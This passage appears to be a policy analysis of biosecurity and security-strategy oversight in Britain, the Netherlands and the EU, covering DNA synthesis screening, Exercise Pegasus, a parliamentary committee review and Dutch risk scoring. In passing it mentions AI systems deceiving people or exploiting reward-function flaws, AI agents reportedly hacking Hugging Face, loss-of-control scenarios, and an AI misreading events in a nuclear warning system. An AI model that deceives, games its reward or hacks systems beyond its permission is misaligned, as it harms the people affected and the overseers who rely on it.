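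Seven months after the guidance, Blair and Hague (2025), in *A New National Purpose*, called for a legal duty on British researchers and companies to buy synthetic genetic sequences only from firms that screen their orders. Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, wrote the report for Blair's think tank, the Tony Blair Institute. Most synthesis already takes place at large companies, and most of those screen voluntarily. A duty on buyers would cover orders placed abroad, which a rule for British sellers would miss. It would do little to stop a criminal who ignored it and found a seller that didn't screen, so a country would probably want both rules. Neither rule alone would deal with benchtop machines, which, according to experts cited in the report, could within two to five years print sequences long enough to make viruses.

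DSIT and RAND Europe then surveyed users to find out how many people followed the guidance, apparently as part of the research on uptake that the government described in its 2026 report. Measuring a voluntary scheme before replacing it is sensible, since a law would add costs for small firms that may already screen. But a company that ignores the guidance has little reason to answer a survey about it, and one that does answer can exaggerate. Inspectors who placed fake orders, as in the invented country, would learn much more. The UK Government plans a "red-teaming" project on the security of pathogens and toxins, though it is unclear whether this will include orders for DNA.

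The government also does not seem to have said what level of uptake would be good enough. If 80% of sellers screened, a minister could call the guidance a success, even though an attacker would need only one of the remaining 20%. Without a threshold set in advance, ministers can use the survey to inform their decision, but they will still have to judge whether uptake is high enough.

There is an economic case for a binding rule. In December 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a cost-benefit analysis of screening, and it presented the analysis to DSIT and its advisers the following month. Lord Vallance, the science minister, told Parliament about the meeting in a February answer (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026), an American report in favour of mandatory screening, cites a British analysis, probably this one,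 which found that each £1 spent on screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits.

Such a figure must depend on a rough estimate of how likely an engineered outbreak is. If the benefits are proportional to that likelihood, screening would still pay for itself as long as the true likelihood was at least 29% of the assumed one (1 divided by 3.5). Ministers should therefore still favour screening if they think the analysts overestimated the risk by a factor of two, but not if they think the analysts overestimated it by a factor of ten.

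In July 2026 Keir Starmer's government said it would decide within 12 months whether the guidance should have legal force. A decision at the end of that period would come four years after the strategy was published. Starmer's government has since left office, so different ministers may make the decision.

Most recently, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (13 August 2026) reported that ministers were considering new biological weapons legislation. One option was to amend existing laws to require laboratories to establish that their customers were legitimate and to pass information to the authorities. This would be the first binding version of the idea. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and ministers had not announced a decision.

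### Exercise Pegasus

The most prominent achievement in the second report is Exercise Pegasus, which the UK Government calls the largest pandemic exercise in British history. It took place in autumn 2025 and was the first national exercise of its kind since 2016. Thousands of people, from first responders to ministers, took part across every region and nation of the United Kingdom. Over three main days, they practised responding to a disease as it emerged, trying to contain it, and limiting the harm once containment had failed.

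The exercise simulated an outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. This was a good choice of disease because, after Covid-19, another influenza or coronavirus exercise would have let people rehearse what they already knew. Epidemiologists, behavioural scientists and others designed the scenario and kept the details secret beforehand, so that participants had to react as they would in a real crisis.

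The published description of the exercise does not mention an engineered virus, a laboratory accident or an attack. The three phases begin once the disease exists, so DNA sellers and their regulators had nothing to do. If nobody released the virus on purpose, the police also had no culprit to find and no second release to prevent. Most of what the exercise tested, such as hospital capacity, communication and data, would matter whatever the origin of the disease. But ministers cannot learn from it how well they would manage a pandemic and a criminal investigation together.

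The government rehearses attacks separately from pandemics. Counter-terrorism police in eastern England and the Ministry of Defence held an exercise for regional emergency services on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. The network of laboratories that traces the origin of pathogens plans a tabletop exercise on a deliberate release. Combining one of these exercises with a scenario on the scale of Pegasus would be expensive, but an engineered pandemic would require both kinds of response at once.

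The test was designed around a single disease, but officials meant its lessons to apply to many diseases and routes of transmission. The plan they tested was for respiratory pandemics, and they still have to adapt it for diseases that spread in other ways.

The findings are not due until winter 2026, long after the three-month deadline that the Covid-19 Inquiry wanted. The government already lists the exercise among its achievements, which is reasonable in that it kept its promise to hold one. But the strategy also calls for tested plans that are "ready", and nobody outside government can yet tell whether the exercise showed that they are.

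### Who else thinks the strategy is on track

King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* gives the most favourable outside view, concluding that the programme had "for the most part, matched ambition with delivery". Its main criticisms were that the government had explained too little about how its many departments and agencies would work together, and that it had favoured technological solutions over research on how people behave in an emergency. That research matters because a vaccine delivered in 100 days will not stop an outbreak if frightened people refuse to take it.

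Their article discusses the first progress report and seems to take most of its evidence from it. It is a thoughtful reading of the government's account, but it does not test whether the Biothreats Radar works or count how many firms screen their orders.

Blair and Hague called the strategy world-leading but thought delivery in its first year had been too slow and responsibility was fractured. They also thought some departments focused too much on chronic problems and too little on severe pandemics or engineered viruses. They wanted a taskforce of biotechnology experts in the Cabinet Office under a national biosecurity adviser. Two months later the government listed a Cabinet Office taskforce of officials and external experts among its achievements, though that taskforce may have existed before their proposal.

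They also pointed out that the UK Health Security Agency had lost 75% of its budget after the pandemic, and that the government had delayed the agency's new laboratories at Harlow until 2036. Since then ministers have announced over £1.83 billion for three biosecurity centres, including £250 million for Harlow during this Parliament, but the business case for Harlow was still awaiting final approval in July 2026. If the 2036 date holds, the laboratories will open six years after the 2030 target for making Britain resilient. The government could still be on track for 2028, as it claims, because its medium-term commitment is only to draw up a roadmap for specialist laboratories.

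The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also reviewed the strategy's first year. According to Blair and Hague's summary, it found strong progress on responsible innovation and drug-resistant infections, and less elsewhere. The responsible innovation outcome includes screening, but if the review came out soon after that first year ended, there was not yet even voluntary guidance on screening. A good mark for a whole outcome can therefore hide slow progress on one part of it. The Centre is well informed but not a fully independent reviewer, since it sits on DSIT's advisory panel and helped with the early work on screening.

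None of the three directly tests the July 2026 claim. Blair and Hague wrote before either progress report, the Centre covered an even earlier period, and King's discussed the first report. For now, the claim depends on statements from the officials doing the work.

Officials' accounts of their own progress have some value, because officials know about secret projects that academics cannot see and many of their claims are easy to check. Anyone can confirm that a pandemic strategy exists or that Moderna has opened its vaccine plant in Oxfordshire. The government also publishes its aims for the coming year, so critics can hold it to them. The White House did not give its critics that opportunity when it chose to track its own biodefence plan internally.

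Self-reporting is a much weaker guide to whether the country is safer. Officials decide which results to include, and in 2026 they labelled no commitment late or missed. Several medium-term commitments would be almost impossible to fail, such as those to "further develop" forensic capabilities or to "participate in negotiations" on a pandemic treaty. Being on track for all of these would not show whether a department could stop an attack.

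The government has better evidence of progress than it publishes. In 2025 the UK Government said it had created an Impact Monitoring Framework, with a range of measures for every outcome, to give "a quantitative account of progress", but the framework is internal. Some of the figures would help an attacker and should stay secret, but others need not, as the seven-hour diagnosis time shows. Before the strategy was written, respondents to the call for evidence had asked for public monitoring. Ministers could start by publishing the share of British DNA sellers that screen every order, which would also show Parliament whether voluntary guidance is working.

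## Parliament's review of Britain's 2025 National Security Strategy

The officials who carry out Britain's biological strategy also write its progress reports. An outside committee of MPs and peers reviewed the broader National Security Strategy, published on 24 June 2025. In March 2026 the committee reported that ministers had promised a great deal without showing how they would deliver it. It asked for yearly progress updates and a named minister for every commitment, and by late 2026 the government had agreed to neither. One of the committee's 21 recommendations mentioned AI, and none mentioned biology.

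### The strategy and the committee

The strategy sets out what the government considers the main dangers to the country and how it will respond. It describes "an era of radical uncertainty", with Russia as the greatest single source of threats. According to Westminster Brief, Pat McFadden, the minister who launched the strategy, told MPs that its three pillars were security at home, strength abroad, and "sovereign and asymmetric capabilities". The last phrase covers what Britain can make or do without depending on other countries, and advantages that rivals cannot easily copy.

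The strategy names biosecurity and the rapid, uncontrolled pace of emerging technologies among its threats, but most of the detail on delivery is in other documents, such as the Strategic Defence Review and the Resilience Action Plan. Readers may have to search several of them to find out whether there is a plan to deliver a particular commitment.

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy has 12 MPs and 10 peers, including Lord Sedwill, a former National Security Adviser. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, was not a member in June 2026. The joint committee can require documents, examine witnesses, appoint specialist advisers and report to both Houses, but it cannot make the government follow its advice.

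Parliament's review also depends on the government to provide the right witnesses. Every previous National Security Adviser since the post began in 2010 had given evidence to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, but ministers would not let Jonathan Powell do so. Powell was a special adviser, a political appointee, and Professional Security's *Call for national security strategy evidence rebuffed* reported that McFadden cited a "longstanding practice" that such advisers do not give evidence. The committee disagreed, and although it met Powell privately in December 2025, according to its *Letter to the National Security Adviser* (2025), it still called the lack of public questioning "an indisputable barrier to effective scrutiny".

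The committee also corresponded with ministers about the agendas of the National Security Council, the group of ministers that oversees this policy. In April, McFadden (2025) offered a new approach to sharing information. The committee and ministers were still exchanging letters about the agendas in February 2026.

### What the committee looked for and found

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (2025) began its inquiry on 17 June 2025, a week before the strategy came out. Members wanted to judge the strategy's overall approach and its coherence across government, find out what would help or hinder its delivery, and identify priorities for spending. They took written evidence, questioned ministers and experts, and held a private event on Russia with former diplomats.

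Unlike the GAO, the committee gave no scores and had no published list of what a good strategy must contain. This let it follow up on whatever its witnesses raised, but made the results depend on who the witnesses were.

The witnesses broadly agreed that the strategy analysed the threats well. In its report of 27 March 2026, the committee mainly criticised the gap between the strategy's commitments and the plans to deliver them. The strategy had no timetable. The committee accepted that officials might have secret milestones, but pointed out that outsiders could not check progress without seeing any. Apart from the security minister's role, the committee could not tell which departments were responsible for which parts of the strategy.

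It was also unclear what the money would buy. McFadden had told the Commons that NATO members would probably agree to spend 5% of GDP on national security by 2035, with 3.5% for core defence and 1.5% for broader security and resilience (Hansard's *National Security Strategy* (2025)). They did agree, and the British government expected to reach the 1.5% by 2027. But his successor told the committee that the 2027 figure would represent "things that we are currently doing", with additional capability to follow later. A country that already spends 1.3% of GDP on resilience, for example, could meet the target without becoming any safer if it also counted the 0.2% it has always spent on telephone networks.

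The committee found one important subject that the strategy had neglected. Charities and peace groups argued that cuts to foreign aid could worsen conflicts abroad and let Russia and China gain influence, with consequences for British security. The committee agreed, and asked for the next National Risk Register to take account of reduced "soft power", meaning influence through aid, culture and broadcasting. An inquiry like this can therefore identify a missing threat if someone raises it and the members take it up.

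### What the government accepted and refused

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy received the government's reply on 1 June 2026 and published it on 24 June. The day before publication, the committee's chair, Matt Western, sent ministers seven further questions in the *Letter to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, 2026). By the time Jarvis (2026), the security minister, replied for the government on 25 August, Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister.

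The table follows the recommendations most relevant to delivery and technology.

| What the committee wanted | Reply published in June 2026 | Jarvis's letter, August 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress updates every year, the first with the reply | Offered public sessions, and confidential ones where appropriate; supplied no separate update | Updates "where appropriate" | Deflected |
| A published list of the minister responsible for each commitment | Said it had assigned departments internally; published no list | Named two ministers as examples | Refused in practice |
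| Ministers to give evidence when asked | Agreed in principle, but wanted to choose which minister | Not among the chair's questions | Accepted in part |
| A review of how the government consults people on security | Described its past consultation | Said it regularly assessed its approach | Deflected |
| Details of the extra capabilities the 1.5% would buy | Repeated NATO's broad categories | Repeated them again | Deflected |
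| The UK Resilience Academy to check plans against the risk register's worst-case scenarios | Agreed, and described its expert panels | Not among the chair's questions | Accepted |
| A statement on national security with each new treaty or economic agreement | No direct answer | Refused | Refused |
| A written definition of sovereign capabilities | Preferred a flexible approach | Offered a private briefing | Refused, with a briefing instead |

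The government said it agreed with many of the recommendations, but it agreed most readily with those that required no change. For example, it accepted advice to work more closely with "middle powers" such as Canada and India, and added that this "largely summarises what is set out in the strategy". Its answer on consultation seems to have been a stock reply, since several of the same sentences appear in a ministerial answer republished by Parallel Parliament.

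The government's refusal to publish a list of responsible ministers is hard to justify. In June it said it had identified specific objectives and given each a lead department and assisting departments, which had to report on their progress. It could therefore easily publish most of that list, leaving out anything secret. In August Jarvis said, for example, that the home secretary was responsible for making Britain a harder target and the defence secretary for readiness to fight a war. He argued that other aims, such as sovereign capabilities, belonged to the whole government because they could involve drones, energy or digital technology.

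He was right that no single department could develop all of these, but one minister can answer for an aim that several departments work on. In the invented country, a published list of who is responsible for each commitment would have shown that neither ministry was dealing with the screening of DNA orders, but only if the strategy had promised screening. Such a list cannot include a threat about which the government has promised nothing.

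Annual updates have the same limitation, but they would give Parliament a regular date to ask what had changed. Western asked how often the updates would come and whether they would be public. Jarvis did not say how often and did not promise any public updates, but he said that Powell would attend further private sessions on request.

The letter nevertheless got the committee a clear answer on treaties, with reasons it could dispute. The June reply had described Britain's policy towards China without answering the committee's recommendation. Jarvis now rejected the recommendation, saying that a statement would have little value if a treaty raised no security concerns and could undermine the agreement if it did. He offered instead to consider reminding departments to take security into account when they negotiate.

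### The missing science minister

McFadden's successor and the security minister appeared at the inquiry's last evidence session, on 26 January 2026. The committee had also asked for a minister from the science department, DSIT, but DSIT declined, arguing that each department should lead on the science and technology within its own security work. The science secretary later agreed to appear, but the two sides could not find a date before the committee published its report.

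DSIT's argument has some merit, since the defence ministry knows more about military drones and the health department knows more about vaccines. But DSIT was responsible for several matters that no other department could explain as well. It kept the AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios, was the only department leading on synthesis screening, and oversaw the AI Security Institute.

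The committee therefore lost the chance to ask the responsible minister in public whether any department had a response plan for those scenarios, or what would persuade the government to make screening compulsory. It might not have received good answers, since a DSIT minister named no plan when an MP asked in writing a few weeks later. But at a hearing, members can follow up on an evasive answer immediately, without having to submit another written question.

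DSIT's absence does not explain everything the committee left out. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, who did attend, was the lead minister for biological security as a whole. The committee could also have required documents from DSIT. It rightly criticised the department's refusal as a failure of accountability, but did not say which questions about technology went unanswered.

### What the scientists told the committee

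On 17 November 2025 the inquiry questioned two scientists, Sir Anthony Finkelstein, a computer scientist and former chief scientific adviser for national security, and Sir Nigel Shadbolt, an AI researcher at Oxford who co-founded the Open Data Institute. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025) is the transcript. The session was about the third pillar, so most questions were about which technologies Britain should develop, and few about how those technologies might harm it.

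Finkelstein's most serious criticism was that the government's ability to gather and analyse scientific and technical intelligence was "inadequate". He mainly meant published information, for example on what other countries are researching, which officials could collect without spies. Shadbolt added that the volume of new research was overwhelming and that certainties in AI could disappear within 12 months. The problem extends beyond industrial policy, because officials who do not know what a new technology can do will struggle to write a realistic scenario for its misuse or to notice that an old scenario is out of date.

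Members repeatedly asked which capabilities Britain needed to own. Finkelstein said the answer should start from threat scenarios, because a list of technologies could not show how much independence the country needed in each. He wanted enough scientific knowledge in Britain for the government to buy wisely, check its supply chains and build up production if necessary. He also said any list would need continual revision.

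Shadbolt's definition of sovereign capability in AI was closer to safety. It included being able to "understand, test and govern" AI systems as well as to build or own them. He said Britain should be able to find out whether a system behaves safely and how it might fail. For example, a system might deceive people, or it might exploit flaws in its reward function, the measure developers use to train it, and so behave in ways nobody wanted.

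Neither Shadbolt nor Finkelstein discussed engineered biology, and nobody asked them about it. Shadbolt came closest when he suggested working out now what data the country would want before another pandemic. Finkelstein offered a "top 10" of technologies that deserved more attention, although the transcript contains only nine. They include neuroscience and "adversarial AI" but not engineering biology. He was listing technologies outside the government's existing priorities, so the omission does not show that he thought engineering biology unimportant.

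### What reached the recommendations

The committee took up this evidence where it concerned industry. It found that the government had no clear definition of a sovereign capability and asked for one in writing, along with a prioritised list of the specific technologies ministers wanted to develop. None of the 21 recommendations covered improving the government's scientific intelligence, starting from threat scenarios, or building up its ability to test AI for dangerous behaviour.

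The committee's choice also made it easier for the government to refuse. Ministers replied that a published list could go out of date and reveal weaknesses to hostile states. Finkelstein had already addressed the first objection by proposing a continuing analysis instead of a fixed list. If the committee had asked for a permanent team to do that analysis and brief its members in private, neither objection would have applied.

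AI appears in the committee's conclusions and recommendations in two ways. The committee concluded that Britain has talented people in AI and should use that advantage. In its recommendation on treaties, it asked the government to consider "AI-enabled harms", along with spying and the intimidation of dissidents, when making agreements. The recommendation followed evidence that Chinese AI services such as DeepSeek could spread misinformation and exploit people's data. This was the only recommendation that mentioned AI, and the government rejected the statements that would have contained this assessment.

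The committee also said it was an outstanding question whether the UK Resilience Academy would examine plans for sophisticated attacks using "novel technologies". It recommended that the academy check plans against the scenarios in the National Risk Register, which apparently has no separate entry for loss of control. The academy could therefore follow the recommendation fully without considering loss of control.

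None of the conclusions or recommendations mentions biology, biosecurity or pandemics. The chapter on security at home lists the planned National Biosecurity Centres among government investments, then concentrates on infrastructure, military reserves and public awareness. The committee used written evidence from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on AI and biological risks, but in that chapter it cited the Centre on resilience funding and checks of vital infrastructure.

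There are reasonable explanations for this. The committee said it wanted to focus on the most urgent challenges and avoid repeating other committees' work. Britain had a separate biological strategy with its own progress reports. Russia was also attacking Ukraine and sabotaging targets in Europe, whereas nobody had released an engineered virus. But if the one committee that covers security across every department leaves technology to specialists, someone still has to compare the dangers of technology with other threats. The private event on Russia was meant to test assumptions about a threat that the government already ranked first, and a similar event on AI or biology would have had more assumptions to test.

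### The strategy under the new government

Lawless (2026) reported in *UK leader Burnham gathers his Cabinet after sweeping away Starmer supporters* that Burnham removed many of Starmer's allies from the Cabinet in July 2026. He kept the strategy, however. In a written parliamentary answer on 20 October, Uma Kumaran, replying for the Foreign Office, said that the government's approach was still "rooted in the 2025 National Security Strategy". She added that many of the trends it identified had intensified, including sabotage, spying and cyberattacks by foreign powers. The question was about international rules, and she did not mention AI or biology.

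On 30 June, in Starmer's last weeks as prime minister, the government published the Defence Investment Plan, which the committee had wanted as soon as possible. The plan sets out £298 billion of spending on the armed forces over four years. Burnham had accepted its publication before he took office, although ministers still had to find about £5 billion in savings, according to New Statesman's *The global crises Andy Burnham cannot escape* (2026). He also persuaded Powell to stay as National Security Adviser. Jarvis's letter did not offer to let Powell give evidence in public.

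The exchange of letters also did not take up the subjects the committee had missed. None of Western's seven questions mentioned AI, biology or the absent DSIT minister. He wrote before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, so he could not have asked about that. Jarvis wrote afterwards, but his only reference to AI was to "prioritising sovereign AI solutions" when the government buys from British companies.

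SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity* noted that Burnham's changes included the appointment of a new AI minister, which may be the most useful change for the committee. The minister, Narayan, works in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the strategy. If the committee invites him to explain how Britain would respond to a loss of control, the government will find it harder to argue that the question belongs to another department.

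## Risk analysis and strategy updates in the Netherlands and the European Union

In the Netherlands, a network of research institutes assesses technological dangers on the same grid as other threats, such as Russia and floods. Its 2022 analysis scored more than 60 scenarios, but apparently none about an engineered pathogen or an AI system beyond human control. Dutch security policy was still based on that analysis in June 2026. The European Union plans a similar assessment for all its members by the end of 2026, and does not seem to have published it yet.

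### Who does the Dutch analysis

The Netherlands analyses the risks, compares them with its ability to cope, and then writes a strategy. The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts, founded in 2010, carries out the risk analysis and describes its method in the *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2022). Seven organisations form its core: the public health institute RIVM, the applied research organisation TNO, the foreign policy institute Clingendael, the consultancy SEO Amsterdam Economics, the research centre WODC, and the civilian and military intelligence services. Universities, companies and regional emergency bodies join when the core needs their expertise. The National Coordinator for Security and Counterterrorism, an office of the justice ministry, commissioned the 2022 analysis.

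The analysts chose threats by reading earlier studies, asking experts in the network and looking at recent disasters. They then wrote scenarios by combining "building blocks", such as the kind of attacker, the weapon and the number of victims. Experts scored the scenarios in January and February 2022, mostly online because of Covid-19.

The network publishes a scorecard for each scenario, with reasons for the scores, so outsiders can check the results. *Themarapportage internationale en militaire dreigingen*, its report on international and military threats, includes a scorecard on a new Russian nuclear weapon. The card shows that experts disagreed about whether there were concrete signs of the scenario happening, and it gives a range of three likelihood classes around the final score. Britain keeps its full risk assessment, the NSRA, secret, so the public cannot see this kind of disagreement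 there.

### How the scores work

The network starts from six national interests: territory, physical safety, the economy, the environment, social and political stability, and the international legal order. It divides these into 18 criteria and scores each scenario from A to E on its likelihood and on the harm it would cause under each criterion. The table shows the likelihood scale and the two impact criteria that are easiest to count.

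| Class | Deaths | Cost | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under 10 | Under €50 million | Below 0.05% |
| B | 10 to 100 | Up to €500 million | 0.05 to 0.5% |
| C | 100 to 1,000 | Up to €5 billion | 0.5 to 5% |
| D | 1,000 to 10,000 | Up to €50 billion | 5 to 50% |
| E | Over 10,000 | Over €50 billion | 50 to 100% |

The upper limit of most of these Dutch classes is ten times the lower limit, compared with five times for most of Britain's likelihood bands. If new technology raised the five-year chance of a disaster from 0.6% to 4%, the Dutch score would stay at C, while the British one would go up a band. Wide classes better reflect the uncertainty when experts can only guess at the order of magnitude, but they are bad at showing that a risk is growing.

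Unlike Britain, the Netherlands uses the same period, five years, for accidents and attacks, so a reader can compare the two directly.

For deliberate acts, the experts use descriptions instead of percentages. Class C means that a scenario is plausible but nothing concrete points to it. Class D requires a scenario to be highly plausible, with some indication that it will happen. An attack of a kind nobody has tried or visibly prepared can therefore score no higher than C, however worried the experts are. A catastrophic scenario in class C would still rank among the most serious on the grid.

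A low likelihood score can also reflect either a small threat or good defences against it. The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts did not assess resilience separately, but assumed the country's existing defences were in place when scoring. It rated multiple simultaneous terrorist attacks "unlikely" partly because Dutch defences were good. If ministers read that score as proof that the danger was small and cut the counter-terrorism budget, they would weaken the defences that helped keep the score low.

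### Where biology and AI sit

The network has two categories for threats that do not fit its scored scenarios. Latent threats are developments that may do serious harm in 10 to 20 years, although the government may need to act on them sooner. Wild cards are conceivable but less plausible events whose consequences would probably be very large. The analysts describe both without scoring them, so neither appears on the grid.

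| Threat | Treatment in 2022 | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic of a new respiratory virus | Scored scenario | Somewhat likely (C) | Catastrophic (E) |
| Terrorist attack with anthrax | Scored scenario | Unlikely (B) | Substantial (B) |
| Russian influence campaign using deepfakes | Scored scenario | Very likely (E) | Serious (C) |
| Advanced AI-driven cyberattacks | Latent threat | None | None |
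| Nuclear war after an AI system misreads events | Wild card | None | None |
| Pandemic of an engineered virus | Apparently no scenario | None | None |

The gap in the last row is partly due to how the network divided its work. The infectious disease team considered natural outbreaks and those caused by accidents or human error. It left deliberate release to the team for international and military threats, according to the network's *Themarapportage infectieziekten* (Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, 2022). That team wrote one scenario about a biological attack, in which far-right terrorists release anthrax in a temporary mosque at the 2024 Paris Olympics, killing between 10 and 100 people.

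Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so this attack infects only the people who inhale the spores. The first team studied contagious diseases and the second studied an attacker, but nobody seems to have scored an attack with a contagious disease. Planners in Britain could have overlooked an engineered virus in the same way, since it would have fitted two entries in the 2020 register.

The team could have built a larger scenario from the same building blocks. It picked "fewer than 100" victims for its anthrax attack but "more than 1,000" for a nuclear strike in the Middle East, and it could have combined the higher figure with a biological weapon. If the experts had scored a contagious engineered virus that killed 30,000 Dutch people and cost €60 billion, and had thought it plausible but seen no concrete signs of it, the scenario would have scored E for deaths and costs and C for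 likelihood. Those scores would probably have put it beside the respiratory pandemic near the top of the grid.

Setting the anthrax attack in Paris also kept its scores down. The scorecard in *Themarapportage internationale en militaire dreigingen* marks costs and disruption to daily life as "not applicable". Those ratings would be hard to defend for the same attack in Rotterdam, because Dutch authorities would have to close and clean the building. Readers can question the ratings because the scorecard is public.

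The network warned that scientific advances in biology were bringing dangerous applications within reach of non-state actors, but it did not develop a scenario for an engineered pandemic. Low likelihood was no reason to leave one out, since the network scored four radiation and chemical accidents, including one at the Borssele nuclear plant, and rated them all "very unlikely". It included them to find out whether such accidents could threaten the whole country.

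AI got more attention, but mostly outside the risk grid. The exception is a scenario in which Russia uses deepfakes, among other tools, to inflame Dutch arguments about refugees and Covid-19. The network expected that people without technical skill would soon be able to make convincing fakes, a forecast that has held up well. The network also pointed out that using AI to balance the electricity grid could give hackers new ways in.

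The network's timing on cyberattacks looks worse. It listed advanced AI-driven attacks among the threats that might matter in 10 to 20 years, but within four years the GAO described attackers using AI agents for several stages of an attack. The network may have had still more advanced attacks in mind, and it said that some latent threats needed immediate action. But a planner who used only the scored scenarios would have found no AI-driven attacks to prepare for.

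The wild card comes closest to a loss of control. In this scenario, Russia gives AI a larger role in its nuclear warning system and promises that a person will always check the result. During a crisis in the Caucasus, the system mistakes several separate events for signs of a coming surprise attack and starts the procedure for a nuclear response. The scenario was thoughtful for early 2022. Although the analysts did not think it plausible enough to score, it shows that they could imagine people relying on a machine they could not correct in time.

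### From the analysis to the strategy

The Dutch government (2022) sent the analysis to parliament, saying that the network's work gave it a sharper view of a wider range of risks, including long-term ones. Ministers presented the resulting strategy, *The Security Strategy for the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (Dutch government, 2023), on 3 April 2023. It runs until 2029, has twelve lines of action, and covers accidents and natural hazards as well as deliberate threats. In their covering letter, ministers mentioned building in spare capacity, stopping unwanted transfers of knowledge and technology, and telling the public more about how to prepare.

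The comparison of risks with existing capabilities comes between the analysis and the strategy. The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts explained that its scenarios could help with this. If a scenario involved many casualties, for example, officials could check whether enough medical care would be available. But the network left this comparison for others to do later. Its report does not score capabilities for each risk, so readers can see which disasters would be worst but cannot tell which ones the country is least prepared for.

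The chapter on infectious diseases goes furthest towards such a comparison. Laboratories had become much faster at identifying pathogens, but Covid-19 had exposed shortages of intensive care, ventilators and places to isolate patients, and a few foreign companies controlled the supply of vaccines and protective equipment. The network called the problems with the response "known". In both 2016 and 2019, it had ranked a pandemic highest for impact, together with flooding from the sea. Despite these two warnings, the country still lacked much of what it needed in 2020. Better analysis would not have fixed this, because the country had yet to pay for the beds and ventilators.

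One weakness of the 2022 pandemic scenario is that it describes a respiratory virus much like Covid-19 but somewhat worse. The network kept separate scenarios for influenza, so the Netherlands did not rely on a single disease, as Britain had before 2020. Still, independent analysts are evidently as likely as officials to base their scenarios on the most recent disaster.

### Updates since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, just after the expert meetings. The network knew that the war had made some scenarios more likely, but it did not change the scores, because that would have meant rewriting the scenarios and bringing the experts back. It judged the results robust enough to use anyway. This was a reasonable way to protect the method, but a process that cannot be updated for a war within five months will also be hard to update for a new AI model.

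The government issues shorter updates between full analyses. VRBN's *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid juli 2024* (2024), a regional safety authority's summary of one update, reports that most threats had grown since the last full analysis. On 6 December 2024, ministers also sent parliament the Dutch government's progress letter, *Voortgangsbrief Veiligheidsstrategie voor het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden* (2024). These updates are useful because a government that waited until 2029 would be working from very old material. But neither is a new analysis in which experts score every threat again.

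The Netherlands does not seem to have published a comparable risk analysis since 2022, or a full mid-term review of its 2023 strategy. In June 2026, the Dutch government (2026) still described both documents as the framework for all ministries. Experts scored the scenarios in the 2022 analysis nine months before the release of ChatGPT, and those scores will be seven years old if the framework lasts until 2029.

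The Dutch could update their risk analysis without starting again. Since the scenarios and reasons are public, the network could reassemble the experts on one theme whenever the evidence changed. Cyberattacks would be a good first theme, because the analysts could move AI-driven attacks from the list of latent threats to the grid and score them.

### The European Union's missing assessment

The European Union can draw on many national risk assessments, but it has no assessment of its own that covers every kind of risk. In October 2024 Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland, published *Safer Together*, a report on civil and military preparedness that the president of the European Commission had requested. He recommended that the EU carry out a comprehensive risk assessment for the whole Union and put at least a fifth of its budget towards security and crisis preparedness.

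The Preparedness Union Strategy followed in March 2025, with 30 main actions. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to JOIN(2025)130* (2025) says that the strategy builds on Niinistö's report. It also acknowledges that the EU mostly reacts to crises, makes too little use of foresight and early warning, and has no integrated assessment of threats and how one might set off another. The strategy includes plans for such an assessment, a crisis dashboard for decision-makers and a platform for sharing lessons.

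The European Commission aimed to finish the assessment by the end of 2026, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. In a later progress report on disaster resilience, the Commission repeated the 2026 date and said that Europe still needed better data and analytical tools for this kind of work. The deadline has not passed, and it remains unclear how the Commission will rank threats or what it will say about AI and engineered biology.

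PreventionWeb's *Analysis of risks Europe is facing*, a preparatory study, gives some idea of the possible method. It examined 47 risks to provide evidence for the strategy, using scientific publications and reports by EU institutions. It paid attention to emerging risks, risks that cross borders, and unlikely events with a very high impact. This focus is promising for anyone worried about engineered pathogens. A review of published work can identify a danger that has never occurred, as long as somebody has written about it, but it cannot draw on secret intelligence about who might be trying to cause it. National governments hold most of that intelligence.

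An EU assessment could be particularly useful for made-to-order DNA. Companies in one member state can sell to customers in all the others, so a buyer refused by a seller that screens its orders can try one in another country that doesn't. A government that assesses only its own country's sellers might find that they all screen orders and wrongly conclude that the risk is under control.

National governments may not want the Commission to go much beyond analysis. *The EU's Preparedness Union*, published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, warns that the strategy tries to scale a national idea up to European level, and asks Brussels to define where it adds value. Only eight member states want the EU to play a stronger role, it found, and some governments lack the resources or the tradition for such broad preparation. Most member states would be content with an assessment that described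 new threats but left each government to respond. Under that arrangement, however, a careless DNA seller could stay in business unless its own government acted.

Senior officials reviewed the strategy's first year at a conference in March 2026. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' announcement, *EU hosts high-level conference to mark one year of its Preparedness Union*, the programme concentrated on wildfires and lessons from Russia's war against Ukraine. Both deserve attention, but Europe has long experience of both. If the organisers also focus the assessment on familiar emergencies, it will lose much of its value.

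### What the EU's auditors can check

The European Court of Auditors examines how the EU raises and spends money. It can audit the Commission, EU agencies and national bodies that handle EU funds, and assess both whether officials followed the rules and whether a programme achieved its aims. Its recommendations are not binding. National security is the responsibility of each member state, so the Court cannot audit the Dutch strategy as the GAO audits American ones.

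The European Court of Auditors can examine how well the EU protects itself. *Cybersecurity of EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (2022), one of its reports, concluded that preparedness did not match the threats. Some bodies managed their cyber risks far better than others, and because many of their systems were connected, a weakness in one could expose the rest. The report called for binding common rules and more resources for the EU's computer emergency team. The EU adopted a regulation with such rules in 2023, but the Commission had proposed it in the same month that the report came out, so the regulation cannot be attributed entirely to the audit.

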